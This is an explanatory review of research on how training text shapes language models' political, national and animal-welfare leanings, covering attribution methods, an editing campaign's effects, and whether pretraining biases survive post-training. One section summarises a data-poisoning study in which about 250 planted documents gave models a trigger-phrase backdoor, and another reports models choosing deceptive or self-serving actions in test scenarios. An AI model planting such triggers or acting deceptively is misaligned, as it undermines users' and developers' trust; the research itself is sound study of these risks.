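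OpenAI and Anthropic don't need the Chinese government's approval to release a model, so the rules can't directly explain why GPT and Claude are more favourable to that government in Chinese. Foreign law may still affect them indirectly. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% for freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. One refusal, from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, included the explanation that criticising leaders could be illegal in China. Such caution could come from training text about the laws, the developer's safety training, or both.

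Post-training is harder to rule out. A developer may use fewer example conversations in Chinese than in English, or raters who prefer different answers in each language. Post-training may also remove a leaning the model picked up in pretraining. Since outsiders can't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic train their models, the audits measure the combined effect of all training stages.

The evidence makes it likely that state-influenced text contributes to the Chinese–English gap in American models. Nobody knows how much of the gap this text explains, and nobody has measured how much of its contribution comes from an encyclopedia.

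### How a block shrinks an encyclopedia

Ruwiki's editors rewrote articles to suit a government, but a government can also reduce an encyclopedia's influence by blocking it. Earlier research that Yang and Roberts cite found that China's 2015 block of Chinese Wikipedia reduced its page views by about 3 million a day. Another study found that after a 2005 block, contributions fell among mainland users and also among people outside China who could still edit, apparently because having fewer readers made the work less rewarding.

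Those lost contributions also left less text for training models. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. If articles in both were equally long, a developer who used both in full would get about 6% of the encyclopedia text from Wikipedia. Baidu Baike's size also attracts developers. Yang and Roberts note that researchers building advanced Chinese models increasingly used it, and that embeddings trained on it did better on certain tasks.

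The gap between the two is smaller in web crawls. Judging by the CulturaX figures, Baidu's site accounts for about 0.1% of Chinese documents, only two and a half times Wikipedia's share, and Baidu's share includes pages that aren't encyclopedia articles. Crawlers outside China can still access Wikipedia, but the block has left less text there for them to collect.

The effect on a model also depends on the subject. Baidu Baike has no article on the June Fourth Movement, so Chinese Wikipedia could supply much of what a model reads in Chinese about the protests. Wikipedia's articles on the Communist Party compete with Baidu Baike's and with other web text. For some political keywords, almost a quarter of web documents contain state media's wording.

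## Can a small editing campaign change how a model treats a subject?

Researchers shifted Llama 2's answers about China by training it on 6,400 extra articles. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers, have written far less. They add sourced passages on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles about supermarkets, fast-food chains, politicians and similar subjects, and their records list 125 edits on 115 pages. In June 2026, Brazilek and colleagues published the first attempt to trace the effect of a real editing campaign of this kind on language models. In their abstract, they report that a small group of volunteers can shape how AI systems discuss animal welfare.

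The authors have a stake in that answer. Jasmine Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that tries to make models more compassionate towards animals. Alexa Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, whose campaign the paper studies, and Maria Navas is independent. The paper discloses ties to animal welfare organisations and suggests that several hundred more edits would be a cheap way to influence future models. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and most of the measurements are easy to check against the claims.

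### How TrackStar compares a passage with a question

The paper uses two methods of data attribution, which estimate which training texts influenced a model's behavior. Both use gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's weights. Each number shows how the loss on a piece of text would change if that weight increased slightly. Training uses this list to decide which way to move the weights. If a passage and a question would move the weights in the same direction, training on the passage should make the model better at predicting the question.

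Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, turned this idea into a method called TrackStar. It has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the passage and the gradient for the question.
2. Divide each number by its typical size for that weight, so that a few weights with large gradients on every text don't dominate.
3. Compress the billions of numbers to 65,536 with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between lists.
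4. Turn down the directions that all the questions share, such as those that only reflect how the questions are phrased.
5. Scale both lists to length 1 and take their dot product, which gives their cosine similarity.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the question's list is (0.6, 0.8). A passage with the list (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so a training step on it should help with the question almost as much as a step on the question itself. A passage with the list (0.8, −0.6) scores 0 and should make no difference.

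Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages it had trained on. They trained the model for one more step on a passage TrackStar had selected and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The increase was about two and a half times as large as with passages from a keyword search, but the keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact in question. TrackStar also selected some irrelevant passages. For a prompt about the city where Cadillac was founded, its top result was an advertisement for a comics podcast. TrackStar's results are therefore informative mainly when averaged over many questions.

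### What TrackStar found

Brazilek and colleagues wanted to compare each campaign passage with another section of the same article, to hold the article's popularity and subject constant. Only 31 of the 115 pages had both a clearly separate animal welfare section and a suitable second section, such as one on the company's history or store locations. These pages gave 36 pairs, or 72 sections.

They also wrote 80 questions about animal welfare ("What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?") and 90 general ones about the same companies and people ("How many stores does Supermarket D have?"). For each question, TrackStar ranked the 72 sections using Llama 3.1 8B. If the ranking were random, half of the top sections would come from the campaign.

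| Sections counted | Campaign share, animal welfare questions | Campaign share, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

The campaign's sections were clearly overrepresented for animal welfare questions but not for general ones, so better writing or greater length can't fully explain their scores. But this mostly shows that sections about animal welfare resemble questions on the same subject. If anything, it is surprising that almost a third of the top five were about something else.

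The general questions are a weaker control than they look, because many are about stores, history or revenue, which the control sections cover. The control sections still didn't come out ahead on these questions, perhaps because each is related to only a few of them, while every campaign section is related to every animal welfare question.

TrackStar can also score passages the model never trained on, including ones written after its training ended. The 68% therefore suggests how training on the campaign's edits would affect Llama 3.1, but it doesn't show whether the model's actual pretraining included those edits or was affected by them.

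### How MAGIC estimates the effect of removing a document

The obvious way to measure a document's effect on a model is to retrain the model without it. For 236 documents, that would take 236 extra training runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a way to estimate all the results from a single run.

Each document *i* gets an importance $w_i$, which is 1 if it counts normally and 0 if it is left out. Call the finished model's loss on a question *f*. MAGIC calculates how fast *f* changes as $w_i$ moves away from 1, and extends that straight line down to 0:

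$$f_{\text{without } i}\approx f-\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

If the loss on the question is 2.500 and the derivative is −0.004, the predicted loss without the document is 2.504, so the document was lowering the loss slightly.

To calculate the derivative, the program saves the model's state at every training step, then works backwards from the effect of each final weight on the loss. At each step, it adds up how much the documents used there contributed, then calculates how earlier changes would have passed through that step. A document's total includes indirect effects, such as an early text changing what the model learned from later ones.

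MAGIC predicts well how removing training examples changes a model's losses, at least on small jobs. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters, then retrained it without random sets of 1% of its training examples. MAGIC's predictions of the new losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones, while the older methods they tried did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because the effect of removing data isn't linear. The predictions also hold only for one run, with the same starting weights and the same order of documents. Each question takes three to five times as much computing as the training itself, so nobody is going to use MAGIC on the full pretraining of a commercial model.

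### Ten out of ten, five times

Brazilek and colleagues therefore used MAGIC on a short fine-tuning run. They further trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on 236 documents. Half were the 118 campaign passages left after they discarded empty records, and the rest were random passages from WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. They repeated the run five times with the documents in a different order.

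In every run, all ten of the most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were campaign edits. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten were, which is what chance would give. The average gap in influence between the campaign's passages and the random ones was 6 to 30 times as large for animal welfare questions as for general ones. It was still statistically significant for general questions in four of the five runs, so the paper's statement that the edits had no effect on unrelated questions is slightly too strong. (A small effect there would be natural, since the edits at least name the companies.)

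The researchers also checked MAGIC's predictions by actually leaving out five subsets of documents in each of ten runs, five runs for each set of questions. The predicted order of the results was right in all ten. The chance of getting five results in the right order by luck is 1 in 120, so ten successes are convincing. However, the paper reports a *p* value of less than 10⁻²³ for each run, which can't be right with only five subsets.

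The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison is weak. A random WikiText passage might be about a battleship or a pop song, so we'd expect it to teach a model less about a supermarket's hens than a passage about those hens would. Animal welfare text from any other source would probably have outperformed the random passages just as easily. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include any such text, and that they can't separate the effect of the campaign's framing from the effect of the subject.

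They could have used the pre-edit versions of the same articles, but decided against it because the old versions share names and some subject matter with the new ones, which would weaken the contrast. However, measuring the campaign's effect requires that comparison, because the models would have trained on the old versions if the campaign hadn't happened.

The questions are also a problem, because the paper's examples are bare questions or search phrases, such as "Supermarket D animal welfare", with no answer attached. The loss on such a query apparently measures how well the model predicts the words of the query itself. A passage that puts "animal welfare" near the supermarket's name will lower that loss, regardless of how it affects the model's answer.

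The edits that repeatedly ranked in the top ten gave concrete facts with dates, like the cage-free pledge in the supermarket example. A section on a restaurant's plan to phase out eggs from caged hens, and on an organisation's complaint about slow progress, made the top ten in four of five runs. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position rarely ranked high.

### Perplexity

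For the last experiment, Brazilek and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the campaign passages alone and another on the random passages alone. They compared the copies by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 0.1. The perplexity is therefore 10, the same as if the model had chosen each token at random from ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

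| Model | Perplexity on campaign text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on campaign text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Training on the campaign's text lowered the model's perplexity on that text from 11.9 to 8.4, a 29% drop. The 32% in the abstract comes from comparing this model with the copy trained on random passages, whose perplexity had risen slightly. The probability the model assigned to a typical token rose from about 8% to 12%.

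The abstract also calls the test text "held-out", meaning the model hadn't trained on it. But according to the description of the method, one model trained on all 118 campaign passages and then predicted the same passages, and there is no mention of any being set aside. If so, part of the improvement is memorization. The copy trained on random passages also improved on those by about as much (26%), so the experiment shows that a model gets better at predicting whatever it trains on, which was not in doubt.

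### Did the model learn a stance or a vocabulary?

Later in June 2026, Brazilek herself came to distrust perplexity as a measure of values. In *Assert, don't describe*, she and Harper Dunn used it to compare passages with and without moral language. The differences looked large at first but almost disappeared when they rewrote the passages so that both kinds contained nearly the same animal welfare words. They concluded that the model had been "learning AW [animal welfare] vocabulary, not AW stance". MAGIC also gave them unstable results, and they attribute its earlier success to the Wikipedia study comparing passages on entirely different topics.

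They then built a better test of 50 questions, each with two prewritten answers that use nearly the same vocabulary. One answer favours animal welfare, and the other acknowledges the concern but ends with a different conclusion. They measured the model's preference as the average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer minus that of the other answer.

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions, with an average preference of 0.774. Fine-tuning on 100 short passages about animal welfare usually lowered that average. Passages with moral vocabulary raised it to 0.891, but matching passages in neutral, procedural language lowered it to about 0.72. In a larger model, Mistral 7B, the preference mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

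This is a problem for the Wikipedia campaign, because Wikipedia's rules require sourced text in a neutral tone. A model could become much better at predicting such text but score slightly lower on a preference test meant to measure concern for hens. The drop may come from fine-tuning on any small set of similar passages, and it may not happen in pretraining. Brazilek and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the campaign's edits, so even the direction of the edits' effect on a model's stance is unknown.

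Training text can change how a model answers questions about animal welfare if there is enough of it and it has the right content. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated helpful AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model then scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% when it was trained on question-and-answer pairs instead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so the grading may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing about animals. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

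Those documents came to 5.12 million tokens. If the campaign's 118 passages average 200 tokens each, they total about 24,000 tokens, less than 0.5% of that amount. The passages also describe egg pledges and votes on farm bills, not how an AI assistant should feel about animals.

### How diluted would the edits be in a large model?

Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, among which 125 edits might seem to vanish. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect in such models is only two to five times weaker than in their experiment. They assume a commercial model that trains on 15 trillion tokens, gives Wikipedia three times the weight of other text, and passes over it three times. They assume that their own small model trained on about 1 trillion tokens with no extra weight for Wikipedia. The dilution is then

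$$\frac{15}{3\times3\times1}\approx1.7,$$

which they round up generously.

Some of these inputs are wrong. In The Pile, a collection the paper cites, Wikipedia's extra weight consists of the three passes, so multiplying by both counts the same thing twice. With a single factor of 3, the dilution is 5. With the 0.7 passes that Olmo 3 made over its Wikipedia text, it is about 21. Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, the model's documentation, gives up to 9 trillion tokens of pretraining, not 1 trillion. (It also gives a data cutoff of December 2023, so the model can't have met any later edits in pretraining.)

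Correcting the 1 trillion to 9 trillion would shrink the dilution or even turn it into a gain, which suggests that the formula measures the wrong thing. The formula compares one model's pretraining with another's, but the experiment measured the effect of the edits in a fine-tuning run of 236 documents, half of which came from the campaign.

The exposure share gives a more honest comparison. If the 118 passages have 200 tokens each, and a model sees them three times in a run of 15 trillion tokens, their share is

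$$\frac{118\times200\times3}{15\times10^{12}}\approx 4.7\times10^{-9},$$

or about 5 in a billion. In the experiment it was about half. That is a difference of roughly a hundred million times, not two to five.

The strongest argument for the campaign is that an edit's effect depends on its share of the text about its own narrow subject, as with the village politician's article, so the effect need not be a hundred million times smaller. If the rest of the training data contains 1,400 tokens about a regional supermarket's egg policy, a 200-token edit seen three times supplies 600 of the 2,000 tokens on that subject, or 30%. For a global fast-food chain with 1.2 million tokens about its treatment of animals, an edit of the same size, also seen three times, supplies 0.05%.

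Brazilek and colleagues also expect newspapers, press releases and trade journals to reinforce the edits, because these sources report the same pledges and broken promises. This probably strengthens what a model learns about a well-known chain. But a model trained on fifty newspaper reports of a broken promise would have learned of it without the edit, so the campaign accounts for less of the result when there is more reinforcement.

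### 250 documents and a trigger

Security research has found that a very small share of the training text can change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

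The larger models did not need many more planted documents, as they should have if influence shrank in proportion to the total amount of text. This supports the view that other text does not simply dilute a small campaign's edits, and it fits the idea that a campaign's influence depends on its share of the text about its subject. The trigger phrase appeared in no other text, so the models learned everything about it from the planted documents.

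Changing a model's values differs from planting a response to a trigger phrase, because many other people write about the same subjects. Hens, eggs and supermarkets appear in recipes, farming manuals, company reports and campaign leaflets, all of which affect what the model predicts. A trigger response also leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged, whereas a changed view of animal welfare would have to show up in answers to many differently worded questions without the trigger phrase. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the trigger-phrase research, cautions that the planted behaviours were simple and low-stakes, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the response.

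An edit about a regional supermarket's egg policy is more like the trigger than an edit about a global chain is, because little else is written about the subject. The trade-off for campaigners is that their edits are most likely to affect a model on the subjects that the fewest people will ask about.

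## Do leanings learned in pretraining survive post-training?

The experiments on the Wikipedia campaign's edits did not include post-training, but chatbot users only interact with models that have been post-trained. The effects of small interventions may disappear, as the benefit of the documents about compassion for animals did after further training on unrelated instructions. Leanings present throughout a training set seem more likely to persist.

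### Political leaning in six training sets

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron and three colleagues measured the political leaning of the training data for three open models. They had both pretraining and post-training data for OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, but only pretraining data for Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took between 190,000 and 315,000 documents from each dataset and had a language model label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the neutral documents had no political content.

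| Training set | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | OLMo 2, main pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2, last part of pretraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| SFT-mix | OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 12 |
| DPO-mix | OLMo 2, preference tuning | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

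The classifier's mistakes could account for some of this imbalance. On 4,434 news articles that people had labelled, it was right 75% of the time. It rarely confused left with right, but it labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles as left-leaning and only 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6, which is about the same as in the pretraining sets. It must mislabel ordinary web pages as left-leaning much less often, since it gave that label to only 4.2% of Dolma. Still, if many of those labels are wrong, the errors alone would produce a similar imbalance.

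As a check that doesn't depend on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from news outlets whose leaning they knew, correcting for the fact that most outlets on their list lean left. Left-leaning outlets still supplied 59% to 65% of the documents, or fewer than two for each document from a right-leaning outlet. The imbalance toward the left is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

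In Dolmino, the higher-quality text used in the last tenth of OLMo 2's pretraining, Wikipedia is among the main sources of left-leaning documents and Conservapedia among the main sources of right-leaning ones. This ranking counts documents, so a site as large as Wikipedia can appear in it even if only a tiny fraction of its pages leans left. Conservapedia is small, so a much larger fraction of its pages must lean right for it to appear. Most of the political text comes from other sources, with blogs contributing more than the encyclopedias on both sides, as do *The Guardian* and HuffPost on the left.

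### Matching the text with the answers

To find out whether the models lean the same way as their data, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one calling for free childcare. They asked for agreement or disagreement 2,160 times per statement, varying the wording and the instructions. A model's stance is

$$S=\frac{A-D}{A+D},$$

where *A* is the number of times it agreed and *D* the number of times it disagreed. A model that agreed 1,620 times and disagreed 540 times would score 0.5. They sorted the statements into eight policy areas, including migration and social welfare, and scored the training documents on the same areas by counting those that supported or opposed each policy.

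The two sets of scores match well, with an average correlation of 0.87 over seven model-dataset pairs in the paper's 2026 revision. For OLMo 2, the correlation with Dolma is 0.88 for the base model and 0.93 after both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. OLMo 2 also leans in much the same direction before and after post-training, favouring a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposing free-market economics and strict limits on migration. Base models show weaker stances, mainly because they answer the same question inconsistently.

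Each of these correlations is calculated from only eight points. With so few, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.98, so the rise to 0.93 isn't good evidence of a real increase. Pythia's 0.63 isn't statistically significant. The document scores are also rough, because two human annotators agreed only moderately on which policies a text supported.

A more basic problem is that the stances in the pretraining sets correlate with each other at 0.97 to 0.99, so OLMo 2's answers would probably match the Pile, which it wasn't trained on, about as well as they match its own data. The pretraining and post-training data clearly disagree in only one policy area, open foreign policy, and the theory fails there. The pretraining documents lean against it, but the base models, which had seen no post-training data, lean in favour. Ceron and colleagues suggest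 this is because the statements are mostly about the European Union, while the documents are about topics such as Guantánamo and the Middle East. That is plausible, but it also shows that the policy categories match statements to documents only loosely. They also acknowledge that the correlation between the models' answers and the pretraining data doesn't establish a cause.

### What it takes to cancel a leaning

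There is a mathematical reason to expect some persistence. In reinforcement learning, developers usually reward good answers and also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the model that strikes the ideal balance between the two:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

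Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, and *r* the reward for that answer. β sets the balance between the reward and the penalty, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this result as a case of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as new evidence.

For two competing answers, $Z_x$ cancels out:

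$$\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(A)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(B)}=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(A)}{p_{\text{base}}(B)}\,e^{\beta(r_A-r_B)}$$

Suppose a base model is four times as likely to answer "yes" as "no" when asked whether supermarkets should stop selling eggs from caged hens. Tuning multiplies those odds by a factor that depends on the rewards. The two answers become equally likely only if the scaled reward for "no" exceeds the one for "yes" by ln 4, or about 1.39.

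| Scaled reward advantage of "no" | Odds of "yes" to "no" after tuning | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 1.39 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 17% |

How hard it is to reach 1.39 depends on β. A reward model trained on pairs of answers gives a difference of 1.39 when raters prefer "no" four times out of five. If β is 1, raters therefore have to lean toward "no" as strongly as the base model leans the other way. If β is 10, the penalty is weak, and raters need to prefer "no" only about 53% of the time.

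The first row of the table probably matters most in practice. If raters never compare answers about caged hens, or judge them only on clarity and politeness, the reward difference is near zero and the original four-to-one ratio remains.

Real training only approximates the ideal result that the formula describes. It also usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, which has no such penalty and can change the odds before any reward is used.

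### Reward models have leanings of their own

A reward model can also carry a leaning from pretraining, because developers normally build it from an existing language model. This might help explain why the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts leaned left.

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared how the models scored words from two psychologists' lists. One list covers agency, or individual achievement (success, skills), and the other covers communion, or relationships (love, friends). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The effect was moderate, at 0.40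 to 0.43 standard deviations.

In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preferences, but the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any post-training.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and data. The gap narrowed early on, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers to make it small. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen remained different from both even after that much training, and one publicly available pair still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. (The method behind that pair deliberately preserves more of the original model, so it isn't a typical case.)

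If a reward model inherits the base model's leaning about caged eggs, post-training could accidentally strengthen it. A scaled advantage of 0.5 for "yes" would raise the odds of that answer from 4:1 to 6.6:1.

The evidence for inheritance is good, but it comes from one-word answers, and the reward models in the training experiments started from versions of Llama and Gemma already trained to follow instructions. Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture and in nearly all their training data, and nobody knows which texts led to Llama's leaning toward freedom and Gemma's toward love.

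### The same post-training after different pretraining

A causal test has to change the pretraining text and keep the post-training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by varying text about how AI systems behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary text, and another got the same text plus synthetic stories and articles, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well under pressure. A third got added documents in which AI systems behave badly.

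The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them self-serving or deceptive. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the good examples 9%. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Afterwards, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25, so most of it survived post-training.

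The model trained on bad examples, by contrast, started out worse than the ordinary model, at 51%, but did better than it after post-training. A leaning can therefore survive post-training in one direction and not in the other. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

The post-training in this experiment only weakly targeted the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples mostly covered refusing dangerous or offensive requests, while the test measured deception and power-seeking. The pretraining intervention was also far stronger than a slant in some encyclopedia articles. It made up 1% of pretraining, or about 5.5 billion tokens, comparable to the whole of English Wikipedia and all in favour of one kind of conduct.

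### Stereotypes learned in the first 7% of training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied when leanings appear by testing more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

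In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has a billion parameters, the score rose sharply during the first 130,000 steps, about 6.8% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. It then changed little through the rest of pretraining and post-training. Models tended to prefer stereotypes whose words occur together unusually often in their training text.

Post-training changed the models' preference for some kinds of stereotype, but in no consistent direction. The average preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

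The researchers also scrambled the word for the group ("Italy"), then restored the model's internal signals one place at a time to see where the stereotype came back. It came back in nearly the same places before and after post-training. Signals from the base model also restored the preference in the post-trained model, and vice versa, so post-training seems to leave the underlying associations in place.

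Other choices made less difference than one might expect. Ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training had similar overall scores, although scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. Twenty-five mixtures of pretraining text also gave broadly similar profiles.

These stereotypes occur all over the web, but a model can hardly learn a view about a village politician in the first 7% of training if the politician's article only comes up near the end. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The tests also compared the probabilities the models assigned to given sentences, which are weak evidence of what the models would write to a user.

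### Which methods remove a preference

A developer who wants to remove a leaning could try different post-training methods. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DPO is a kind of preference tuning that raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

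Researchers took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. They built training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the answers matched one group's majority view, then trained three base models on these sets in five ways: supervised fine-tuning alone, or supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. A model that matches the Democrats on 90 questions and the Republicans on 30 has an agreement score of 90/120, or 0.75.

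All five routes exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the examples took the Democratic side, the model typically took it more than 70% of the time on those questions. Letting the model reason before answering brought its answers close to the proportion in the data. On questions the training hadn't covered, the models shifted in the same direction but less.

To test whether a political leaning could be removed, Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set moved all of them to the middle. DPO on a balanced set left them close to where they had been, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. For some training routes that included GRPO, no mixture of answers restored balance.

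GRPO probably works poorly on a very partisan model because the model gives the same answer every time, so all its answers get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. The formula implies a similar problem, since an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a scaled reward advantage of about 14 to become as likely as the model's usual answer.

Even when post-training reverses a leaning, the reversal may be easy to undo. Liu and colleagues partly undid the last stage of training in several models. Those whose original preference had been reversed by the later stages switched back on 21% to 59% of the questions, depending on the direction of the reversal and the number of stages. Models that had leaned the same way throughout switched on at most 6%. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports a similar rebound, in which post-trained models quickly returned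 towards their pretraining behaviour once they were trained further in the opposite direction.

All these preferences came from fine-tuning on survey answers. A preference learned from billions of pages of pretraining text could be harder to remove, or easier if it was less extreme to begin with.

### When post-training sets the values

The opposing view is that post-training decides what a model says, whatever it learned before. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training with 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the training examples. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised by 0.38 the probability that a small Llama model would be neutral on immigration, mostly within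 the first tenth of the run. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, made the same model more supportive of immigration. The developers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to have views on immigration.

Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances very little. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took the same stance and differed in style, so the reward did not favor one stance over another. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs that took opposite sides, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, still hardly changed it, apparently because it penalizes moving away from the starting model.

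Supervised fine-tuning can replace a stance if its examples cover the subject. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, and can't say whether the old stance was gone or just less visible.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, claim that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models on invented incidents between two countries, asking which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. After post-training, Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven families, the shift was in the direction expected from the developer's home country, though only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Six out of seven isn't statistically significant by a simple count.

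Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a neutral score for a base model may mean only that the question didn't reveal its leaning. Base models answer unreliably, which is also why Ceron and colleagues found weak stances in them. The result for Qwen depends on the format too. When Qwen had to give its reasons before choosing, it picked China and the other country about equally often, and the odds at that point were only a little over 2 to 1.

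Bladon and Bent's own figures also contain weak evidence of a leaning from pretraining. All seven base models were more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese than in English, though some only slightly. If language made no difference, all seven would shift the same way by chance about once in 64 tries. We would expect this shift if Chinese training text is more favourable to China, as Waight and colleagues' work suggests. But Bladon and Bent had a language model translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, and that style alone might have caused the shift.

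A better way to separate the effects of the two stages is to swap the instruction data of two models, finetuning base model A on B's data and B on A's. A bias came from pretraining if it stays with the base model, and from post-training if it moves with the instruction data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used this method on cognitive biases, which are departures from rational decision-making, and found that they originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. Nobody seems to have run the same test on geopolitical biases.

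### Neutral answers with a leaning underneath

Both sides could be right if post-training changes how a model answers but leaves most of what it learned in place. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model completed them in whatever partisan voice the wording suggested. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described Medicare for All neutrally and gave arguments on both sides of abortion.

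Tam found a direction inside the model that distinguishes Republican from Democratic language. Post-training cut the range of scores along it by more than three quarters, but the direction remained, and pushing the model along it could make the output partisan again. Tam found the direction in the post-trained model, so the base model's scores don't necessarily measure partisanship.

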